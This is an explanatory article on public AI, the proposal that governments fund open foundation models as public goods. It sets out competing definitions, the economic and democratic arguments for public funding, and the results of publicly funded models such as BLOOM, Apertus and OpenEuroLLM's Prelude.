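# Public AI: the case for government-funded open foundation models as public goods

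## What public AI means and who proposes it

Public AI is the proposal that governments fund artificial intelligence that anyone can use and that is accountable to the public, so that the most capable systems do not come only from private laboratories. Supporters compare it to libraries, the postal service and public broadcasting, which people fund collectively and which exist alongside commercial alternatives. The money could go to supercomputers, training data, models that anyone may download, or a finished service such as a chatbot. Researchers and civil-society groups in North America and Europe developed most of the idea between 2023 and 2025. They all object to a few companies controlling both the best models and the computers used to build them, but they disagree about how much of the remedy the state should own.

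### Models, weights and the stack

The proposals mostly concern foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and other people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training produces the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of them.

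Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. After training, every request still takes computing power, because a computer has to run the model's weights to produce an answer. This step is called inference. A government that pays only for training gets a file of weights, and must also fund inference to offer a service.

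Writers on the subject picture these ingredients as an AI stack, in which each layer rests on the one below. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, names computing power, data and models as the three core layers. Other authors add applications and oversight on top. Control is most concentrated at the bottom, in computing power. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held 90% of the market for advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Hardly any government could own the whole stack, and most of the definitions below allow for that.

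Developers also differ in how much of their models they release. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have published weights but not training data. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Sieker and colleagues report that within a week of DeepSeek-R1's release on the sharing site Hugging Face, users had posted more than 500 modified versions. But nobody outside the company can check what an open-weight model learned from or rebuild it from scratch. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, all under licences that allow reuse. People often call both kinds "open source". The Model Openness Framework, an attempt to clarify the terms, divides a release into 16 components and ranks it in one of three tiers. In May 2025, Sieker and colleagues found very few state-of-the-art models that were fully open.

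### Where the idea came from

The idea of public AI predates the name. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early academic statement of the case, lists forerunners going back to a 2019 *New York Times* op-ed that called for a public research consortium. In April 2023, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, by Schneier, Farrell and Sanders, called for a "public option" in AI that government would develop and all citizens could use. In general, a public option is a publicly provided service offered alongside private ones at a set price and quality.

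Two of the three, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, followed in June with an essay in *Foreign Policy*, "Build AI by the People, for the People". In the passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) reprinted, they concede that the federal government is not a model of transparency and cannot keep data perfectly safe, but they judge the risk of leaving AI entirely to Silicon Valley too high. AI will affect the public like few other technologies, they write, so "it should also be developed by the public". The Public AI Network (2024) credits them with coining the phrase "public AI" in this essay. By March 2024, Schneier and Sanders, writing with Norman Eisen for Brookings, were presenting public AI as a counterbalance to private AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (2024).

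Longer papers followed. The Public AI Network published one by people at Metagov, the Aspen Institute, Chatham House and similar bodies in August 2024, for an event at the Library of Congress, and revised it that October. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, released a paper by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman on 30 September 2024. The Bertelsmann white paper, supported by the European think tank Open Future, came out in May 2025. The Network's acknowledgements include Schneier, Sanders, Marda, Sun and Tarkowski, and Brandon Jackson of the Network reviewed the Bertelsmann paper. Because these groups know one another, their agreement counts for less than agreement among unconnected groups would.

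### Three definitions

Each group sets three conditions. Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can practically be excluded from it, a definition the next section discusses. Writers on public AI often use the term more loosely, for any shared resource.

| Public AI Network | Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* | Sieker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
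| Public access: everyone can use essential capabilities, free or at cost | Public goods: open, shared resources at every layer of the stack | Public attributes: components are accessible, open and interoperable |
| Public accountability: the public has ultimate control | Public orientation: the needs of people whom the market serves badly come first | Public functions: the system serves stated public goals |
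| Permanent public goods: lasting funds, and protection against private capture | Public use: priority for applications in the public interest | Public control: the public governs, funds or produces the infrastructure |

Sieker and colleagues try to fit all the earlier proposals into their own scheme, but the match is loose. For example, they classify Mozilla's "public use" as public control, although it concerns which applications to build and doesn't specify who governs them.

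Proponents disagree most sharply about the role of the state. The Network observes that governments used to secure lasting public control through ownership, which may not be feasible everywhere. It would accept philanthropic money or public-private partnerships, provided that investors cannot later restrict access to the result. It would even accept companies that give the final say to a representative assembly instead of shareholders. Sieker and colleagues also require public control but not state ownership.

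Mozilla is warier of government. According to a summary by Sieker and colleagues, Marda, Sun and Surman list overdependence on public funding among the ways public AI could go wrong, and they want an ecosystem in which neither large technology companies nor national governments can decide AI's future alone. By contrast, *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, adopts the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's definition, which requires layers of the stack that the public provides, owns and operates. The definition also includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies, such as rules against one firm controlling several layers. Mozilla also calls for antitrust action, Tech Brew (2024) reported, but as one of several policies that would support public AI.

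Mozilla says it wants public AI to complement private companies, not replace them, and The Decoder described the paper's aim the same way. *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), Mozilla's announcement of the paper, compares public AI to buses that share the road with cars and a national post that works beside private couriers. Mozilla calls for "a whole parallel AI ecosystem" that can run on non-commercial incentives and is large enough to act as a counterweight. Nonprofit work was far from that scale in 2024, when the announcement put nonprofit laboratories' combined spending on open source AI at nearly $1 billion, against hundreds of billions for private AI.

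Sieker and colleagues ask for the most openness. They want governments to back fully open models, but would allow restricted access to sensitive data, such as health records. Mozilla wants open resources at every layer. The Network's test is whether people can use the system, free or at cost, so a hosted service that charged a modest fee could pass without anyone downloading the weights.

The groups also aim for different levels of capability. Mozilla asks developers for open models that are competitive with private ones. The Network would let public services compete on price, trustworthiness or command of a local language. Sieker and colleagues want at least one "capstone model", permanently open and democratically governed, at or near the frontier, meaning the highest level of general capability at the time. But they also warn governments against an expensive race with commercial laboratories,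 and they admit that a public model could soon be obsolete. These aims conflict because commercial spending determines where the frontier is. They propose surrounding the capstone with smaller, specialised models and spreading the work across many contributors. This would make falling behind less damaging, but it would not keep the capstone near the frontier.

### The gradient of publicness

Sieker and colleagues use a six-level "gradient of publicness" instead of a yes-or-no test because few projects, if any, meet all three of their conditions. They rate each level on attributes, functions and control.

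| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Components that companies share | PyTorch, software for building models | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure with a public purpose | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4. Components from public or civic providers | Common Voice, Mozilla's speech dataset | High | Moderate to high | High |
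| 5. Full stack on commercial computers | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low for computing |
| 6. Full stack on public computers | Alia, a Spanish model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

OLMo, a language model from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, shows how projects are placed on the gradient. The institute publishes the model's weights, code and training data, which earns it a high rating for public attributes. But OLMo stops at level 5 because the institute trained it on Google's machines and offers it through Google's cloud, leaving the public little control over the computing power. The institute had also used LUMI, a supercomputer in the EU's largely public network, for an OLMo release in 2024. The choice of machine alone can therefore move a project along the gradient.

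Projects at higher levels of the gradient are not more public in every respect. Common Voice rates higher on public control than Alia, which is two levels above it, and Hugging Face has clearer public attributes than the AI Factories. The order mostly reflects how much of the stack a project covers. Alia is placed at the top as a system free of commercial dependencies, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of the chip market, since public supercomputers depend on that market too. The gradient is more useful as a checklist of what a project lacks than as a ranking.

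### What governments would build

The least ambitious form is a set of shared building blocks, one or more at each layer, which companies, universities and hobbyists could use. The Network calls these horizontal platforms. In 2024 it listed existing examples of public computing power (the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States), public models (SEA-LION, which Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages) and public oversight (the UK AI Safety Institute). It found no public counterpart to the expert-written datasets that companies buy, and no public marketplace for applications.

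A full public utility would go further and run the whole service, from the computers to the user interface. The Network would model it on the US Postal Service and the BBC, and Jackson has proposed a British AI Corporation based on the BBC. Such a utility would need a large initial investment, though existing public building blocks would reduce that cost, and it could then earn revenue from fees. The Network knew of no working example in 2024.

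Other proposals start from problems the market neglects. The Network suggests a public medical adviser, a tutor and very local weather forecasts. Mozilla's examples are smaller and closer to existing work: detecting illegal mines, matching cancer patients to clinical trials and helping citizens deliberate. The Network also argues from history that narrow public projects can produce general infrastructure. ARPANET, a US government research network, introduced techniques that the internet still relies on, and physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, developed the web to share their data.

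CERN is also the model for the best-known international proposal. The Center for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", a central laboratory with its own researchers and a broad mandate to work with universities and industry. Daniel Crespo and Mateo Valero prefer an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker, in which companies from several countries would coordinate and pool their capacity. Sieker and colleagues like the idea of pooling capacity but do not endorse any single institution. They advise that any CERN for AI start by assessing how much computing power each institution needs, since public programmes often buy computers before deciding what to use them for.

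### Sovereign AI, open source AI and state shareholdings

Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a state controls, or can rely on without foreign suppliers. It may be entirely closed to the public, as when a defence ministry runs a secret model on its own servers. The Network sees demand for sovereign AI as an opportunity for public AI, since governments could spend on public systems what they now spend on licences for private models. Sieker and colleagues are more critical. They argue that sovereign programmes treat computing capacity as an end in itself, seldom attach public conditions to the money, and can strengthen the dominant suppliers they buy from. *Public AI*, a summary of the white paper on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that most national efforts cannot compete at the frontier, and recommends that countries work together.

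Open source AI overlaps with public AI but doesn't address funding or governance. A company that publishes its model's weights this year can stop next year. The Network learned of another problem from the team behind GPT-SW3, a Swedish language model. Without public computers to run a model for users, even a public-spirited team can reach the public only by giving the model away. Commercial hosting companies then profit from it while the team keeps looking for grants.

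In 2026 American politicians and executives discussed another arrangement, in which the government would own part of the private AI laboratories. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump would meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them. Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders of the *Foreign Policy* essay) wanted a 50% stake. No legal mechanism existed for either plan. In July, Moon (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading AI company.

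A 5% government stake in an AI company would meet none of the Network's three conditions for public AI, though headlines such as Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) make it sound like public AI. The treasury would receive a share of the profits, but the company would still control the weights, the data and the prices. Owning half the shares might give the state real control, but it would still have to decide to open the models or lower the price, and as a shareholder it would lose money by doing so.

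## The economic and democratic arguments for public funding

A government can get a share of AI's profits by taxing companies or buying their stock, so it needs another reason to fund open models. Proponents offer an economic reason, that markets undersupply goods everyone can share, and several political reasons involving monopoly, accountability and national security. Nearly all of these arguments are theoretical, and each depends on premises that may not hold for AI.

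### Why weights and inference are different goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a supplier can keep out people who don't pay. The approach goes back to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom later set it out as a two-by-two table. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University study for the Asian Development Bank, give these examples:

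| | Suppliers can exclude people | Suppliers cannot exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods: food, clothing, smartphones | Common-pool resources: fish stocks, forests, groundwater |
| Non-rival | Club goods: streaming services, toll roads, cinemas | Public goods: national defence, street lighting, clean air, knowledge |

Markets handle non-rival goods badly. A company has little reason to light a street, because it can't withhold the light from people who don't pay. It can charge for a seat in a cinema, but when the cinema is half empty, the price keeps out people it could have admitted at no cost.

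Published weights are close to a public good because copying the file costs almost nothing, one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's, and the publisher cannot recall downloaded copies. Inference is closer to an ordinary private good because computing time used for one person's request is unavailable to others, and whoever owns the computer can refuse to serve anyone.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier models "impure public goods". It compares AI to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers have to hire a guide. The books are still a public good, but only people who can afford a guide benefit from them.

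The theory of public goods thus supports paying to train and release open models, but it doesn't by itself support paying for everyone's inference, which Tan and colleagues also want. A government could still subsidise inference out of fairness, or because one person's use benefits others, but those arguments need their own evidence.

In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) try to prove that companies choose too little openness. In their mathematical model, a company restricts access until the extra profit no longer outweighs the future growth in users, technology and reputation it would give up. A planner acting for society would restrict access less, because they would also count benefits to outsiders, such as research that builds on the company's AI model. But much of this conclusion comes from the paper's assumptions. Zhang and Zhang assume that openness directly increases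 the benefits to outsiders, while harm grows only with usage and market share, and companies can offset it by spending on safety. If openness itself made misuse easier, the planner might prefer more restriction.

Zhang and Zhang also score five language models on non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to outsiders, weighted equally. Meta's Llama comes first at 0.77 and Alibaba's Qwen second at 0.63, ahead of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Open models start with an advantage because non-excludability measures ease of access. Without that component, Qwen would drop to fourth.

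### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows when public funding pays. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $0.1 million to run for each institution. Over its life, it would be worth $1.2 million to each of 100 large hospitals and $0.2 million to each of 400 small clinics.

| $ million | Company charges 1.2 | Company charges 0.2 | Free public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions using the model | 100 | 500 | 500 |
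| Value to them | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of serving them | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Net social gain | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Company's profit | 10 | −50 | none |

A company that has to charge everyone the same price earns the most at $1.2 million. That price excludes the clinics, although each would gain more from the model than it would cost to serve. If a government pays for training and releases the weights, everyone uses the model. Society then gains $50 million instead of $10 million, and the extra $40 million comes entirely from the clinics' use of the model.

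Several things could eliminate that $40 million. A company that could charge hospitals $1.2 million and clinics $0.2 million would serve everyone and produce the same $50 million without public money. A public laboratory that spent $140 million on the same model would do no better than the company charging one price. The same would be true of an efficient public laboratory if raising $100 million in taxes cost the economy another $40 million in lost activity.

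The cost of inference can reverse the result. If inference cost $0.25 million per institution, the clinics would no longer run the model even with free weights, because running it would cost them more than it is worth to them. The hospitals would get $120 million of value for $25 million of inference and $100 million of training, a net loss of $5 million. If the government also paid for inference, the clinics would use the model too, and the net loss would grow to $25 million.

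### When companies already give models away

If a company already gives away an equally good model, all 500 institutions can use that one. A public model then costs another $100 million and adds no new users. Its only benefits are that it stays available if the company stops giving its model away, and that it is accountable to the public.

Critics of public AI say that the market already provides cheap access and that companies already release capable open models. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can stop. They cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's Llama models, and Alibaba's withdrawal of the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026. These examples show that free access may not last, but people can keep using the weights they have downloaded, and another company may offer a replacement. Governments also cut programmes, and Tan and colleagues don't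 show that public funders are more reliable.

In the example, if the institutions would otherwise have nothing, a public model is worth $150 million to them after the cost of serving them. This suggests that training one in advance for $100 million pays only if the chance of withdrawal is above two thirds. A government that could train one quickly after a withdrawal would do better to wait. Tan and colleagues claim that more public investment is "very unlikely to hurt", but this doesn't account for what else the money could buy.

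The case for public funding is stronger on transparency. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the details of post-training, and without these, outside researchers can't check safety claims or fully explain a model's behaviour. A fully open public model would provide both, so it would be worth something even alongside a free private one, though Tan and colleagues don't try to estimate how much.

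In January and February 2026, Stinckwich and colleagues asked 37 experts, recruited by email and LinkedIn, how much ten attributes matter in an AI system that serves as a digital public good. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated free access without interference by third parties highest, at 4.70, and being free of charge lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI gave being free of charge 4.46, compared with 3.79 among the others. People who rated open source highly tended to rate public benefit lower, which Stinckwich and colleagues interpret as a tension between openness and safety.

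A small sample of volunteers can reveal such disagreements but can't measure them well. The averages imply that only about 13 of the 37 experts came from the less prepared countries, so the gap of 0.67 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.6. With ten attributes to compare, one gap of that size could well be due to chance, and a correlation weaker than about 0.3 could be too in a group of 37. Every attribute averaged above 4, probably because the experts didn't have to choose between them. The published ratings cover attributes and governance, so they don't show whether these experts want governments to pay.

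Some interviewees in the same study worried that people would use shared systems without contributing, and that the systems would decay for lack of money. One pointed out that a truly global public good has no sovereign state behind it, and said that nobody had yet worked out how to maintain one. These concerns support lasting public funding over one-off grants.

### Natural monopoly and the public option

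Supporters of a public option also worry about monopoly. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could, and AI seems to fit that description. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers pay a great deal up front and little for each query, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. If training a model costs $100 million, two companies that each train the same model spend $200 million to serve customers that one company could serve with a single $100 million model.

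*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people's use of a model generates data, the owner uses the data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. In this theoretical account, the market tips towards a single company once use improves the model strongly enough relative to how fast the data lose their value. Developers once relied on fixed public datasets, which kept that ratio low, but training on human feedback and synthetic data raises it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a 2024 RAND study that also found features of natural monopoly in the market for foundation models.

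So far, several companies compete to build foundation models. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes much of the industry as a concentrated oligopoly, from chips and cloud computing to access to frontier models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that models are becoming commodities and that owning one no longer brings lasting profit. It notes that OpenAI, long committed to closed models, released capable open-weight ones in August 2025. If models are becoming commodities, the monopoly argument for public funding is weak for models and stronger for the computers that run them.

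A public option would limit what private sellers could charge. If a government offered the model in the example for the $0.1 million it costs to run, no company could charge much more for an equivalent. *An Alternative to Regulation* describes public AI as a floor for AI services, which would limit abuses of market power and help countries that dominant companies neglect. It also concedes that the public service must be good, or at least competitive, to avoid irrelevance.

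The benefit also depends on how many competitors already exist. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* uses a version of the textbook Cournot model in which market power equals 1 divided by the number of suppliers. A second supplier cuts market power from 1 to 0.5, but a sixth cuts it only from 0.2 to about 0.17. A public competitor would therefore help most where there are one or two suppliers, as in advanced chips, which is also where governments are least able to build their own.

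Even a true natural monopoly doesn't necessarily require a public model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* recommends a tax on data or compulsory data sharing. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, would combine public systems with the utility-style rules in Vanderbilt's definition. These rules would keep companies out of neighbouring layers of the stack, as American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. They would also require chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms.

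### Accountability, expertise and the record of public projects

One objection to public investment is that utility-style regulation is a better tool. Regulation can require companies to provide access. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had to meet public service duties at regulated rates. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they reply that regulation can curb harm but does little to guarantee access. Their reply does hold when no company wants to build a model, because regulation is less useful then. Their example is GPT-SW3, whose Swedish developers were responding to ChatGPT's poor performance in Scandinavian languages.

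*An Alternative to Regulation*, which Tan and Vincent also co-wrote, argues that a government learns things by building AI that it can't learn by writing rules. Sitaraman and Pascal add that officials with technical experience can judge contractors' bids and notice when a price is too high. This is plausible, even if few people use the public service. But a government might learn much of this by training small models or testing private ones, and neither paper compares those options with building a large public model.

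The democratic argument is that citizens could have an enforceable say over public AI, whereas a company can ignore what a consultation recommends. *An Alternative to Regulation* leaves open whether citizens would exercise this say through hearings, a vote or the system's learning from its conversations with them. The choice matters because a vote could bind an agency and a hearing usually doesn't, so public ownership alone doesn't guarantee democratic control.

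Tan and colleagues accept that public projects may be slow, inefficient and prone to capture by their suppliers or other insiders, but they cite successes such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Covid-19 vaccine programme. These examples show that governments can run large technical projects well, but not how often they do, because both lists leave out the failures. Sitaraman and Pascal do mention the botched launch of the Affordable Care Act website, but they treat it as evidence against contracting out.

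Their reply to the objection that public AI would be too expensive is weaker still. They say that it would complement private investment and that the government has innovated before, but they don't estimate what it would cost. Like the Public AI Network, Tan and colleagues would redirect money that governments already spend on AI. That avoids new spending only if the public system can replace what governments were buying.

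Keeping up is a particular problem in AI. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) criticizes the paper by Sitaraman and Pascal. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, writes that most position papers on the government's role take the government's perspective and are often six months out of date. A public laboratory that needed a year to approve its computers would also fall behind.

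Capture is most likely where a programme depends on the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. Sitaraman and Pascal object that the National AI Research Resource pilot relies on dominant AI companies to contribute computing power. In a later paper, summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Karun Parek group public programmes into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Under outsourced provision or state-corporate fusion, a government could spend a lot of public money and still leave companies in control.

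### National security and abuse by governments

Sitaraman and Pascal mainly argue that the United States shouldn't depend on a few companies for technology it needs to defend itself. A sole supplier can raise its prices, or withhold its product because its owner disagrees with government policy. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. They add that if AI ever becomes catastrophically dangerous, public employees should encounter it first. A government could study such a system in a classified facility, would face less commercial pressure to release it, and has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

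The risk of dependence is real, but public AI would remove only part of it, because a government laboratory would still buy chips from private suppliers. The argument also gives little support to open models, because Sitaraman and Pascal explicitly set aside the debate over open and closed models and expect benefits even from a system that only the government may use. They make a good case for sovereign AI, but a secret model would not be a public good even if it served one, such as national defence.

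A government with its own models could also use them against its citizens, through propaganda or surveillance. This risk is not among the five objections that Tan and colleagues answer, but Sitaraman and Pascal do raise it. They cite the American government's surveillance of civil rights leaders and its bulk collection of data, and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They also argue that public bodies, unlike companies, are democratically accountable. But they only assert that this accountability would protect citizens, and the agencies responsible for those abuses were formally accountable at the time.

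Openness protects people better against propaganda than against surveillance. If a government publishes a model's weights and training data, outsiders can check them for political bias. People with suitable computers can also run the model themselves, where no official sees their questions. Everyone else would use the government's service, and the agency running it could keep their conversations. Some proposals would give the agency a reason to keep them. Tan and colleagues regret that the usage data developers need to improve open models is scattered across separate hosts. A public agency that collected such data to improve its model would also have a record of what citizens had asked it.

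## What publicly funded models have delivered

Governments have funded open language models since at least 2022, and the results show that public institutions can train large models and publish nearly everything about them. The results leave open what would have happened without public money. They also leave open whether a state could reach the frontier, because none of the projects below spent nearly as much as the leading laboratories do.

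### BLOOM and the first Apertus

France gave BigScience, a group of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, computing time worth about €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer. In July 2022 the group released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages. BLOOM was slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, but its design was already out of date. BigScience began training it in March 2022 on about 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly two per parameter. Later that month, DeepMind researchers published evidence that about 20 tokens per parameter would make better use of the same computing power.

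Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The Swiss Confederation funded it, according to an announcement by USI, the university in Lugano (*Apertus*, 2025). The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English.

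*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final run for the larger model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that run would have cost more than $12 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the smaller model. Electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW).

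The engineers had to share Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS, with weather forecasters and other scientists. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack, and CSCS risked having its addresses blocked for everyone. Preparing the text also slowed storage for other users. But CSCS could move computers between groups of users, which helped the team meet its release deadline.

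The Apertus team published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and data preparation scripts. It excluded from the training data any text from sites that had opted out, even if the text was copied before they did. Outsiders can check such claims, and some have. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by an Irish AI accountability group, graded the training data summary for the next version. The summary scored 87 out of 100 for transparency, but its general information section scored only 48 for clarity.

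Apertus also has a published charter of 11 principles for its behaviour. In a survey of about 185 people (a figure inferred from the reported percentages), an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. This is weak evidence of public control, since few people would object to "preventing harm" and nobody had to act on the results. The project also relied on a company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to score Apertus's answers against the charter.

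At launch, Apertus was strongest in languages that companies neglect. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 44.7 on a test of translation into German from Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form of Romansh. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 35.6. The scores measure overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100. In coding and mathematics, Apertus averaged 54.4 and Llama averaged 74.3. The *Apertus* report attributes part of that gap to a type of reinforcement learning that most rival models had used and Apertus had not.

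### Apertus 1.5 against company models

The Swiss team added that training in Apertus 1.5, which it released in July 2026. It also trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion, and added image and audio input. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, tested the result against other models that anyone can download. These are some of their scores, in percent, without the optional mode in which a model reasons at length before answering:

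| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
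| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved greatly in a year, and it now follows instructions nearly as well as the company models. But it scores only 32% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 do far better with fewer than half as many parameters, which also makes them cheaper to run. The Apertus team ran these tests itself, so there is little reason to suspect bias in favor of its rivals.

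The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that public models serve languages and places that companies ignore. The Swiss team behind Apertus wrote SwitzerlandQA to test knowledge of Switzerland, but a Google model scores higher on it than Apertus does. On six multilingual tests of the base models, Apertus 1.5 averages 52.3 and Qwen3.5 averages 53.6, so Apertus no longer has an advantage in widely spoken languages. It may still be ahead in Romansh, but the published comparison there is with Llama 3.3, a model from December 2024.

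Publicly funded models can score higher than these. K2-V2, a fully open model from MBZUAI, a university founded by the Abu Dhabi government, scored 73.3 on MMLU-Pro and 54.2 on GPQA in tests by Xu and colleagues. But it scored only 31.1 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, so it would have been harder to use as an assistant.

### The EU, Singapore and South Korea

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU. Its first official model, Prelude 9B, came out in December 2026. According to the release announcement, the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the data, and the rest is in more than 30 other languages.

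Prelude is only a base model, but the consortium promised an instruction-following version within weeks. The consortium has released the weights, code and training logs, but was still preparing to publish the data from the last phase of training. It reports that Prelude is among the strongest of the open models it tested in several languages, and broadly competitive with fully open models of similar size in English. This is a reasonable start for a research project, but the consortium had no finished assistant to offer the public nearly two years after it began work.

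A rough rule puts the computing needed for training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. It allows a comparison of the three runs:

| | BLOOM | Apertus 1.0 70B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Main public funder | France | Switzerland | EU |
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.37 trillion | 15 trillion | About 10 trillion |
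| GPUs | 384 | Up to 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Operations (×10²³) | 4 | 63 | 5 |

Singapore mostly adapts other developers' models. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For later versions it took open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages. This is much cheaper than training from scratch, and SEA-LION gets better whenever the companies' models do, but the approach works only as long as companies keep publishing weights.

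AI Singapore has also built a version on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*) that it did so because researchers need to know exactly what data a model was trained on. Swiss taxpayers thus helped a project in Singapore that paid them nothing, as expected of a public good.

South Korea runs a contest among companies. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and offered them computing power and data to build models that perform at least 95% as well as leading foreign ones. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. It ruled that Naver, which had used weights from Qwen for part of its model, had not met the requirement to develop its own. In Sitaraman and Parek's terms, the contest looks more like state-corporate fusion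 than a public option. It might produce a better model than a university could, but the companies would control the services built on it.

### How far behind the frontier

The best open-weight models from companies are close to the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the leading open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

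Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but most of these figures come from independent testers. The figures depend on the date, because the gap between open and closed models widens whenever a closed laboratory releases a new model, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in November. The gap also varies by task. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On a test of retrieving several facts from a very long document, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

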